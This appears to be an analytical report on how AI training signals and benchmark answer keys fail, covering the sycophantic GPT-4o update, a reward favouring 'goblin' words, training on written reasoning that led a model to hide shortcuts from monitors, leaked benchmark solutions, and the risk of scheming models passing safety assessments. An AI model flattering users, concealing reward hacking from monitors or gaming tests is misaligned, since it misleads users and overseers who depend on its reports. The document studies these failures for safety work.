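- In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk for some time.

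The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. Thumbs ratings had also helped to train the model, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in the test.

OpenAI decided that the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease and completed the release on 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, usage data and feedback had made the problem clear. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. Some users had the faulty version for up to five days.

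OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. The tests that could block a launch had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had mainly used tests for hallucination and deception to track progress. It has since committed to treating hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

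### The reward that favoured goblins

A less harmful quirk took OpenAI much longer to trace. In November 2025, after the company launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar. Staff looked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher asked them to include "goblin" and "gremlin" after coming across a few of each. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

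Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere. That alone didn't prove a fault in training, because Nerdy's instructions told the model to be playful and to treat the world as strange.

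So staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to examine the training itself, comparing answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It tended to give higher scores to answers containing either word in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the model was playing the Nerdy personality, yet mentions of goblins grew by nearly the same proportion when it wasn't. The same weights produce answers with and without the personality, so a habit that training strengthens in one setting can appear in others. The habit could then spread further because developers often train a model, or a later one, to imitate answers it wrote during earlier training. If some of those answers contain goblins, the model learns to mention goblins even where no reward favours them, and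 its new answers supply more such examples. OpenAI found many in the training data for GPT-5.5, along with unusually frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, about four months after the first check. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins and gremlins even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy setting. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions.

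Removing a faulty reward stops training from strengthening a habit, but doesn't weaken the habit. If answers with and without goblins now earn the same score, training doesn't push the model to stop mentioning them. A principal who drops a faulty grader therefore also has to find the models and data it has already influenced. Filtering the data takes some care because a word can have a proper use. For example, most of the mentions of frogs that OpenAI found were legitimate.

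### Auditing a reward signal with paired answers

Someone who can't judge the answers can still use OpenAI's comparison, because it only requires them to name a feature that shouldn't affect the grade. For each of many tasks, they collect answers with and without the feature and subtract one group's average score from the other's.

Comparing answers within the same task matters because average scores can differ between tasks. Suppose a reward signal gives every answer to a fantasy-writing task 8 points and every answer to a tax question 5, whether or not it mentions goblins. If 80 of 100 fantasy answers and 5 of 100 tax answers mention goblins, the answers that do average 7.8 points and the rest 5.5. The signal appears to reward goblins when the tasks are combined, although mentioning them doesn't change the score on either task.

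Even within a task, answers that mention goblins may be more playful in other ways, so OpenAI's comparison doesn't prove that the words themselves raised the score. As with length bias, a stricter test is to change only those words and score the answer again. If replacing "a small bug" with "a little goblin" regularly raises the score, and swapping other words doesn't, then the mention of a goblin is what raises it.

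The 76.2% is also a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how much the scores differed. Even a small difference can matter. Suppose a feature adds Δ to the score of any answer, and developers penalise the model for drifting from its original version with strength β. Training that balances score and penalty optimally multiplies the odds of the feature by e^(Δ/β). If Δ is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and a feature found in 1% of answers would spread to about 7%. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, 2026) offers a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several training set-ups.

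OpenAI knew which words to test because people had noticed them. A company could instead run the comparison on thousands of common words, but some would show a difference by chance. With 10,000 words and a 5% risk of a false alarm for each, it should expect about 500 false alarms, so it would have to retest the most suspicious words on new answers.

### Google's training on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of cheating. When training acts directly on that reasoning, a model can hide a shortcut (a way to pass without doing the task as intended) by no longer mentioning it. Google analysed an existing small training run of this kind to estimate the effects.

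Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

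| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this rough count, shortcuts the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it did mention fell by only about 10%. The model seems mostly to have written less about each shortcut. Anyone who tracked only the model's words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half.

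In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grader, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model's silence about them, though it comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. Google also counted only the unmentioned shortcuts it could recognise from the solutions.

Google's general policy is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage from the report that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Monitoring a model's reasoning is useful only while the model has no incentive to tailor that reasoning to the monitor.

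*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT stands for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning) describes a technical error in the training of models that Anthropic released. The error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. It had also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

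One of the two checks the article suggests is to read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. With an 8% error rate, about eight would show the fault, and the chance of seeing none is about 0.02%. But an earlier error at Anthropic had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so reading 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. A 95% chance would require at least 30,000 samples.

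The other check is to compare pairs of episodes that differ only in their reasoning and see whether the rewards differ. This could settle a dispute among the article's readers. One argued that the affected tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, were graded only on results, so exposing the reasoning would have had no effect. Another replied that a reward model might well give a lower score to reasoning that stated an intention to cheat.

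It is unclear how much harm Anthropic's error did. The company reduced the exposure for a later model, Opus 4.8, and found no significant effect on how stealthily the model behaved in a sabotage test, according to a passage that another reader quoted. This comparison is weaker than Google's because Opus 4.8 probably differed from its predecessor in other ways too.

### How the faults came to light

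| | GPT-4o update | Nerdy personality | Google's training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| What earned a higher score | Answers that users liked, among other things | A playful style, often with creatures | Reasoning that didn't reveal shortcuts |
| What the usual measures showed | Good evaluations and user tests | No obvious failure | Fewer words about shortcuts |
| What exposed the fault | Use after launch, though some testers had felt uneasy | Complaints from users and staff, then paired answers | An analysis that compared the reasoning with the solutions |
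| What the company removed | The whole update | The personality, its reward and some training data | The grader's view of the reasoning |
| How late | Four days after the release began | About four months after the first check | In a later analysis of an existing run |

The usual measures didn't reveal the fault in any of the three cases. OpenAI's two faults were visible in the answers, so people could notice them without special tools. Google's fault made the reasoning look better, so a person reading it for signs of cheating would have been reassured.

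### When unease should stop a launch

Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unfavorable impressions. In that position, it helps to ask whether the metrics would have looked just as good if the testers were right.

Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Their unease multiplies the odds of a fault by 3, from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, which is a 25% chance. What a good A/B test adds depends on whether it can detect the fault:

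| Chance that a faulty update does well in the A/B test | Chance that a sound update does well | Chance of a fault, given unease and a good test |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 25% |
| 30% | 90% | 10% |

In the top row, users like faulty updates as much as sound ones, so their approval is not evidence against the objection. The GPT-4o launch was probably closer to this row, or worse, since users may prefer a flattering model. In the bottom row, the test result cancels out the testers' unease, and the risk returns to 10%.

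Whether to delay also depends on the costs. If a delay would let the company find and fix the fault, a 25% risk justifies waiting when a bad launch would cost more than four times as much as the delay. At a 10% risk, a bad launch would have to cost more than ten times as much.

If the testers' unease could veto a launch, the same figures imply that the company would block 24 of every 100 updates, and 18 of those would be sound. Giving more people a veto makes this worse. If ten testers each independently object to 5% of sound updates, about 40% of sound updates will draw at least one objection. A tester may simply dislike an unfamiliar style. If the company blocks every update that makes someone uneasy, it never learns which objections were right.

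People's impressions can also conflict with one another. *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, a Czech article in iDNES.cz based on Bloomberg's reporting, describes a split among Google's employees over Gemini 4 Argon. The model had excellent benchmark scores, but some employees doubted that these reflected its real ability, especially in programming, while others thought Google had caught up with its rivals. *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'* (Schoon, 2026) reports that Google stood by the model's performance. If any employee's doubts were enough to stop a launch, this one would have been stopped whether or not the doubts were correct.

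It would be better to pause long enough to test a vague objection. The company can ask the uneasy testers for examples, look for what these have in common, and measure how often it occurs in the old and new versions. It can also have other testers compare answers without knowing which version produced them. If testers were equally likely to prefer either version, nine or more out of ten would choose the old one only about 1% of the time. OpenAI's plan for an optional trial phase before some launches could serve the same purpose, though volunteers who like being flattered might miss the problem too.

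### How far to trust a company's own account

A week after the GPT-4o release finished, OpenAI called its explanation of the failure an early assessment. It said each change may have played a part, and didn't report retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away. OpenAI has better evidence about the goblins, because the paired answers tied them to one reward signal, though it doesn't describe retraining without that signal either. Google had a comparison run, so its claim about cause is the best supported of the three.

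A company has little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, so it is reasonable to believe that these faults happened. It has more reason to prefer an explanation that makes the fault sound easy to fix, and it also chooses which measurements to publish. thezvi complains that Google's report compares Argon with one earlier model on some measures and a different one on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. His clearest example is sycophancy. His complaint concerns other parts of the report, but it is a reason to want the underlying data and not just the company's summary.

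Published cases are also a biased sample, because companies can report only the faults they have found. Anyone can count how often a model uses a rare word like "goblin", but a reward signal that made a model slightly too confident about medicine would be harder to notice and could do more harm. These three cases therefore can't show how often reward signals misfire, or whether users usually notice when they do.

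A company could roughly estimate how many faults it has missed by having two teams look for them separately. Suppose one team finds 12 and the other finds 10, with 6 in common. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, which suggests that it finds about 60% of all faults. If its 12 faults are 60% of the total, there are about 20. Together the teams found 16, leaving about four that neither has seen. The real number is probably higher, because faults that are hard for one team to notice tend to be hard for the other.

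## Audits of answer keys that experts had approved

A principal often tests an AI grader on checked cases from a benchmark whose answers some experts wrote and others approved. But experts who approve an answer don't always work it out themselves, and auditors who re-examined leading benchmarks found many faults.

### How Humanity's Last Exam was made

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released it in early 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, *Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025).

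Each contributor supplied a question, its answer and a written rationale. Several leading models then tried the question. A short-answer question went forward only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. Reviewers with graduate degrees in the field then graded these questions and suggested changes, and the final set was chosen in a second round of review.

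The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Reviewers were told to check that the answer made sense as a possible response, and to expect each question to take three to five minutes. They did not have to verify a rationale if that would take more than five minutes. A plausible wrong answer could therefore be accepted even if only its author had worked through the question.

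### The FutureHouse audit and the organisers' reply

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching the scientific literature, published an audit of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), FutureHouse checked 321 questions with its literature agent, Crow, and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation.

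FutureHouse put the share of contradicted answers at 29%, with a 95% margin of error of 3.7 points. That margin looks too narrow, because the usual formula gives about 5 points for a random sample of 321 questions. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that people have made only five atoms of it, that it is probably a solid, and that papers on the Earth's noble gases don't count it. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

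The organisers later published lower estimates from their own reviews:

| Who checked | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published evidence contradicted it | 29% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | One reviewer objected | 25% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | An objection survived other reviewers and the author's reply | 18% |
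| Organisers | Sample of 300 from all subjects | An objection survived the author's reply | 15.4% |

The second and third rows cover the same questions, so the counting rule alone accounts for 7 points. The remaining 4 points of the gap between FutureHouse and the organisers may come from the choice of questions or from FutureHouse's reliance on published papers. Some contributors based questions on their own unpublished experiments, and a literature search can't confirm those answers.

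Phan and colleagues defend the stricter rule by citing cases where only one reviewer knew of the evidence, such as a decades-old paper, that showed the answer was valid. But question writers had a reason to defend questions that had earned them money or credit, so their replies may have kept some wrong answers from being counted as errors. The true error rate could be above or below 18%. At 18%, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 82% on the subset.

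### Why hard questions collect wrong answers

Many answers in a key can be wrong even if the contributors were careful. Suppose they submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and a filter removes the questions that models can solve. If models solve 80% of the 950 sound questions, the filter removes 760 and keeps 190. It also keeps all 50 with a wrong key, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. Of the 240 questions kept, 21% have a wrong answer in the key.

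| Sound questions that models can solve | Questions kept | Wrong answers among those kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 5% |
| 50% | 525 | 10% |
| 80% | 240 | 21% |
| 95% | 98 | 51% |

The same filter makes the answer key worse as models improve. Human review helps only if reviewers catch wrong answers. In the third row, reviewers who rejected half of the wrong answers and none of the correct ones would still leave 12% of the remaining answers wrong.

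In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempted questions got past the models. If these included every question with a wrong answer key, an error rate of 3.3% among all attempts would have led to an error rate of 18% among the questions that got past. This estimate is rough, because contributors could try several versions of one question and a model sometimes guesses a wrong key. But it shows that fairly careful contributors can still produce a final set with a high error rate.

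### A fuller check in 2026

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports how a team at Alibaba, which also develops AI models, re-examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Outside experts judged each question, answer and rationale, and several models attempted the question eight times. In-house experts then approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

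The 1,143 revisions include questions where only the rationale was faulty, so they can't be used as a count of wrong answers. The models' scores allow a better estimate. Correcting questions or their answers raised GPT-5.2's score by 38 points on those questions and by 10 points on the whole text-only exam. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected questions made up about 26% of the exam (10/38). The same calculation gives 24% to 29% for the six other models in the results. Some of those corrections fixed only notation or wording, but some of the uncertain questions may also need correcting.

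The rise in scores isn't independent proof that the revisions were right. Models suggested some of the repairs and helped check them, so the new key may have moved towards answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final choice, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Faulty questions also distorted comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 fell from 7 points on the original exam to 5 on the revised one. On the corrected questions alone, Gemini led before the corrections and GPT-5.2 led afterwards.

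Among questions that failed the first check, the experts judged 37% of the mathematics answers wrong and 60% right, but they couldn't decide on roughly two thirds to three quarters of the answers in physics, engineering and the humanities. The exam's organisers have also started a regularly updated version, and *FUSE* (2026), a study of ways to combine AI verifiers, drew on a release with 2,477 questions.

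### SWE-bench Verified

An answer key should be better if several reviewers check every item and any one of them can reject it. OpenAI did this for a coding benchmark called SWE-bench. Each problem gives a model the code of a real software project and a description of something to fix. Tests the model can't see then check whether its repair works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 problems, with three independent reviews of each. OpenAI discarded the 68% in which any reviewer reported a serious fault, mostly because the tests might reject valid repairs or the description left out something important. It chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified.

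In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found. At least 59.4% of the problems, or 82, had serious faults:

- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the repair. One set of tests called a function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working repair with a different name would fail.
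- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. In one case the original programmers had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. Faulty tests make a model fail, so problems with faulty tests are more common in that group. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16% of the full set would be faulty.

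The real share could be higher, because an audit of failures is unlikely to find tests that accept bad repairs. Even 16% is above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% for the benchmark, reported in *SWE-bench Verified*. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Three reviewers can miss this many faulty problems when most of the original problems are faulty. Suppose two thirds of the 1,699 problems were faulty and each reviewer independently missed 40% of the faulty ones. All three would miss 6.4% of the faulty problems, or about 4% of all problems. But only 32% of all problems passed the review, so about 13% of those that passed would be faulty. The share would be higher if the reviewers tended to miss the same faults.

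### The recommended replacement

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. It withdrew the recommendation on 8 July 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

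This time OpenAI screened every task with an automated filter, which flagged 286. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks under a researcher's supervision and found 200 broken. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, found 249 broken. Because the filter screened every task, the 30% applies to the whole benchmark, unlike the 59.4%. The 30% could still be too low if the filter missed broken tasks.

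The leading model had meanwhile scored 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete repairs, but the engineers named this as the main fault in only 9.4% of all tasks. Copying may explain some of the other passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' stored histories.

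The company Datacurve also checked SWE-bench Pro, using an AI judge to assess repairs by ten model configurations on 30 random tasks. VentureBeat reports that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong repairs 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. Datacurve promotes a rival benchmark, on which it found error rates of about 1% or less, and its AI judge may have made mistakes. But its sample was random, and its results are broadly consistent with OpenAI's.

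### Signs of a bad key

A principal who can't answer the questions can still ask how the key was made. These signs should make him cautious:

- Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each item.
- Nobody except the author had to work out the answer.
- Writers earned money or credit for difficult questions, with no payment tied to correctness.
- Strong models from different developers agree with one another against the key.

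Humanity's Last Exam had the first three of these signs. Organisers could weaken the incentive to submit bad questions by paying part of the prize only after a second expert reaches the same answer without seeing the first expert's. Paying for accuracy helped in a similar way in Gujarat. SWE-bench Verified had more thorough reviews and no prizes for stumping models, yet many faults survived. A principal therefore shouldn't trust a key merely because these signs are absent.

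Publication in a good journal is little reassurance that an answer key is correct. *Nature* published a paper on Humanity's Last Exam, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), six months after FutureHouse's audit, but we can hardly expect the referees to have reworked 2,500 answers.

### When models disagree with the key

If several strong models give the same answer and the key gives another, the key may be wrong, or the models may share an error, as they often do. Suppose the models agree against the key on half of the questions where it is wrong. The table shows the chance that the key is wrong when they do so:

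| Wrong answers in the key overall | If models share a mistake on 5% of sound questions | If models share a mistake on 20% of sound questions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17% | 5% |
| 18% | 69% | 35% |

When models agree on an answer that differs from the key, a principal should usually trust the key if it was carefully checked. If the key is like that of Humanity's Last Exam, he might trust the models instead, but only if they rarely make the same mistakes on questions that hard. He can estimate how often they do from similar questions whose answers an expert has reworked. He should give no weight to the mere fact that a model disagrees with the key on questions that were chosen because that model failed them.

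The case for a model's answer is much stronger when someone can check it without solving the whole problem. For one mathematics question on the exam, Zhai and colleagues showed that a formula was wrong by counting small cases. A programmer can often run a rejected fix and see whether it does what the description requires.

Agreement among models is weaker evidence when they probably learned from the same misleading source. Another question asked how long a single-dose glass ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile setting, and the official answer was one hour. FutureHouse read the American standard as requiring immediate use and said the confusion probably came from a set of slides online. It also said that AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer, so agreement among models would have supported a wrong key.

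Leaked answers also make models agree with an answer key, even where it is wrong. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an option that the description didn't mention, and the model recalled in its written reasoning which release of the real project had added it. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for some problems. People can check whether their own answer key has leaked by planting a few arbitrary wrong answers in it, since a model that gives several of those answers has probably seen the key.

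When models disagree with the answer key, the safest response is to have the item rechecked before changing the key. Zhai and colleagues did this. They treated widespread failure by models as a possible reason for another expert review, but never took agreement among models as proof. The principal can show an expert both answers without saying which came from the key. If no expert can settle the question, the principal can leave that item out of the score.

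The principal should also recheck some items where the models and the key agree. Suppose a model is right on 600 of 1,000 questions, but the key wrongly fails it on 50 and wrongly passes it on another 50. These errors cancel, so its score of 60% is correct. If he rechecks only the failures, the score will rise to 65%, which is five points too high.

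## Judging work that has no answer key

An expert can usually correct a wrong answer key, because the question has a right answer. But there is no answer key for whether a research proposal deserves a year's funding, or whether a dozen reassuring experiments show that a product is safe, and experts who think hard about such questions still disagree. AI safety research contains many such questions, and developers have begun to hand parts of that research to AI systems.

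### How far researchers agree about proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI judges can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers' preferences had to serve as the answer key, so the team looked for cases where the researchers agreed.

The study began with 93 proposals that professional safety researchers had written for a four-month fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 read each proposal, worked out what question might have led to it, and wrote 80 new proposals for each question. After several rounds of filtering, in which Opus 4.6 did much of the choosing, 135 proposals remained, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal was to measure whether an AI model gets better at evading a monitoring system when it can observe that system from the inside.

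Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety rated the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not joined that researcher's discussion. The table shows the results for proposals that answered the same question.

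| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The researchers' first impressions matched 53% of the time, hardly more than the 50% expected by chance. Baig and colleagues emphasise the rise to 68%, but that figure reflects both discussion and the exclusion of less confident judgments. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement overall. Among confident judgments, agreement rose by 9 points after discussion, but there were only about 70 preferences at each stage, so that difference could be due to chance.

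Recordings of the discussions suggest why talking has limited effect. About 37% of the disagreements had causes that a conversation can clear up, such as a misread proposal, confusing wording or earlier work that one researcher didn't know about. In another 44%, the researchers expected different experimental results, or gave different weight to a proposal's importance, feasibility and novelty, and those differences can remain even when two people understand each other.

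### What the final filter leaves out

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher had scored both with strong confidence after discussion, and the scores were at least two points apart. They included pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and let no proposal appear in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the answer key on these pairs 77% of the time.

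Baig and colleagues had to estimate the agreement rate because often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. They took one outsider's score for each proposal and checked which was higher. On the 50 pairs where a single outsider had scored both, agreement was 83%.

The filter removes most of the judgments that researchers had to make. After discussion, they had 353 preferences between proposals for the same question. They were strongly confident in only 65, and only 19 of those, about 5% of the total, had a two-point gap. On the other 95%, researchers agreed about as often as they would by chance, so there may be no shared verdict for an AI judge to match. A funder choosing between two decent proposals will usually face one of these unclear choices, and even a high score on TASTE wouldn't show that a judge could help.

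Opus 4.6 had already discarded the proposals it rated as weak, which probably made the AI judges look worse. The remaining proposals differed less in ways an AI model could detect. Exam organisers had a similar effect when they kept questions because models had failed them. A model that scores poorly on TASTE may therefore still be able to tell a good proposal from a hopeless one.

### How the AI judges scored

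The best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the researchers' favourite in 60% of pairs, and the worst did so in about 41%. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so any score between 40% and 60% is compatible with guessing. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best score would have reached 60% about half the time.

Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, and from 46% to 58% in a version of the test where it scored one proposal at a time. But both versions use the same pairs, so the second result is only partly independent of the first.

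Fable 5 also did much better on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. It was right on 69% of those 74 pairs, but if it was right on 60% of all 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18, in which both proposals answered the same question. On those 18, the AI judges tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. If a principal doesn't want a judge to weigh some piece of information, he can remove it and see whether the verdicts change.

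Baig and colleagues report that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, even though both are among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the researchers talked to a colleague before giving their final scores, while each model worked alone. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, so the answer key reflects their informed first reactions rather than the views they might have reached after a week.

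### Using later results as a key

A judge that disagrees with the researchers might have noticed something they missed. Later events sometimes show who was right, and two other benchmarks use those events instead of opinions.

Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gives a model a fixed research problem and lets it design experiments. A separate coding agent runs them and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next until it has used up its computing budget. Its taste is measured by how little computing it needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, which means it needed about 43% of the computing. (The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37.)

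The best model beat the experts on TasteVal, while the best model on TASTE barely beat chance. Both results could be right, because the tests differ. A model taking TasteVal is given a problem and learns from each experiment, while a model taking TASTE must choose between whole projects before anyone has run an experiment. Opus 5.5 is also newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested on TASTE.

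In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but did much worse on concrete approaches. Publications show what researchers chose to work on, which depends on fashion and funding as well as merit, so a good idea that nobody pursued could score as badly as a bad one.

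### How a wrong safety assessment could survive review

Judging proposals is only one of the tasks that developers would have to delegate. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to make their successors safe. Each generation helps produce an overall safety assessment of the next, which estimates the probability that the new model isn't *scheming*, or pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, developers release the model, and it helps assess its own successor.

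Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it. They argue that the plan could still fail, for the following reasons.

The argument starts from the premise that some tasks in safety research have no clear criteria and that human judgment on them is systematically flawed. People can sometimes judge reliably without clear criteria. For example, they can't define exactly what a bus looks like, but they reliably recognise one in a photograph. The trouble arises when researchers have to infer how a model will behave when it could do serious harm, because nobody can safely put it in that position to find out. They instead use stand-ins, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and then have to judge how much these reveal.

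The paper also argues that training agents on human approval will concentrate their remaining errors where reviewers don't look. Suppose a body of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. They catch 83 and miss 17. Now suppose training removes nine tenths of the obvious errors but doubles the subtle ones, because work containing them tends to win approval. The reviewers now catch about 12 errors, a drop of 85% that looks like great progress, but they still miss about 17.

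If training left the number of subtle errors unchanged, about 9 would get through instead of 17, and the research would have improved. The argument is therefore strongest when training for approval rewards new kinds of error as well as removing old ones. Wen, Zhong and colleagues found something like this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Training on human-preference rewards did not make their models more accurate, but people with a few minutes per answer accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming problems.

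Bowkis and colleagues give other reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. An agent might make mistakes that no person would, such as giving a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested for scheming. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to read, and some of it may eventually rest on concepts that people can't understand.

Even if every paper is sound, we still have to work out how to combine their results. Ten papers might each give some evidence that a model is safe, but all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper has an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the model is safe and a 40% chance if it is scheming. But there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model is as likely as a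 safe one to get reassuring results. The table shows the chance that the model is scheming if all the results are reassuring.

| Reassuring papers | If the papers were independent | If they share the theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 35% |
| 3 | 11% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.1% |

Someone who overlooks the theory shared by ten papers will underestimate the risk by a factor of about 90. More papers of the same kind hardly help, because none of them tests the theory. Judges on a panel can share errors in the same way, but here the dependence is harder to measure because it lies in assumptions that researchers may not have noticed they were making. Selecting a few key papers would make them easier to combine, but the whole result would then depend on whoever selects them.

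In other sciences, researchers can often correct a wrong conclusion later. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and experiments eventually led them to abandon the idea. But a developer that relies on an overly optimistic safety assessment may discover the mistake only after releasing a dangerous model, when it could be too late to correct.

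Bowkis and colleagues show that the plan could fail in this way but don't estimate how likely that is. Human researchers also share assumptions and defer to fashionable theories, so part of the argument applies to any safety assessment. Whether AI makes things worse depends on how developers train the agents and how well people review their work. Carlsmith argues that reviewers may also have better evidence about a colleague's intentions than about an agent's.

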